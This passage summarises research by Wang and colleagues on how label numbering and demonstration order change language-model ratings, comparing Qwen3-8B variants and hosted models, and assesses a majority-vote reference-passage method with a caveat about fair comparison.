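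Reasoning doesn't reliably remove positional effects either. On the five rating datasets, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was 3.0 points more accurate than the ordinary instruction-tuned version and much less sensitive to whether the demonstrations came before or after the text. But the share of answers that changed when the label numbering was reversed was 9.4 points higher for the reasoning version. All ten hosted models also changed some answers when the researchers reversed the numbering or moved the demonstrations.

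Wang and colleagues did find one procedure that made Qwen3-8B more consistent and needs only the model's written answers. They showed the model one labeled reference passage per class and asked which was closest in sentiment to the new text. For each numbering of the labels, they repeated this with five sets of passages and took a majority vote. On the three datasets with more than two classes, the share of answers that changed when the numbering was reversed was 18.1 percentage points lower than with the ordinary prompt, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

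Getting one answer for each numbering takes ten model runs per text. Voting over five prompts tends to make answers more stable whatever the question, and the ordinary prompt had no vote. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the repetition. A fair test would give the ordinary prompt five votes too.
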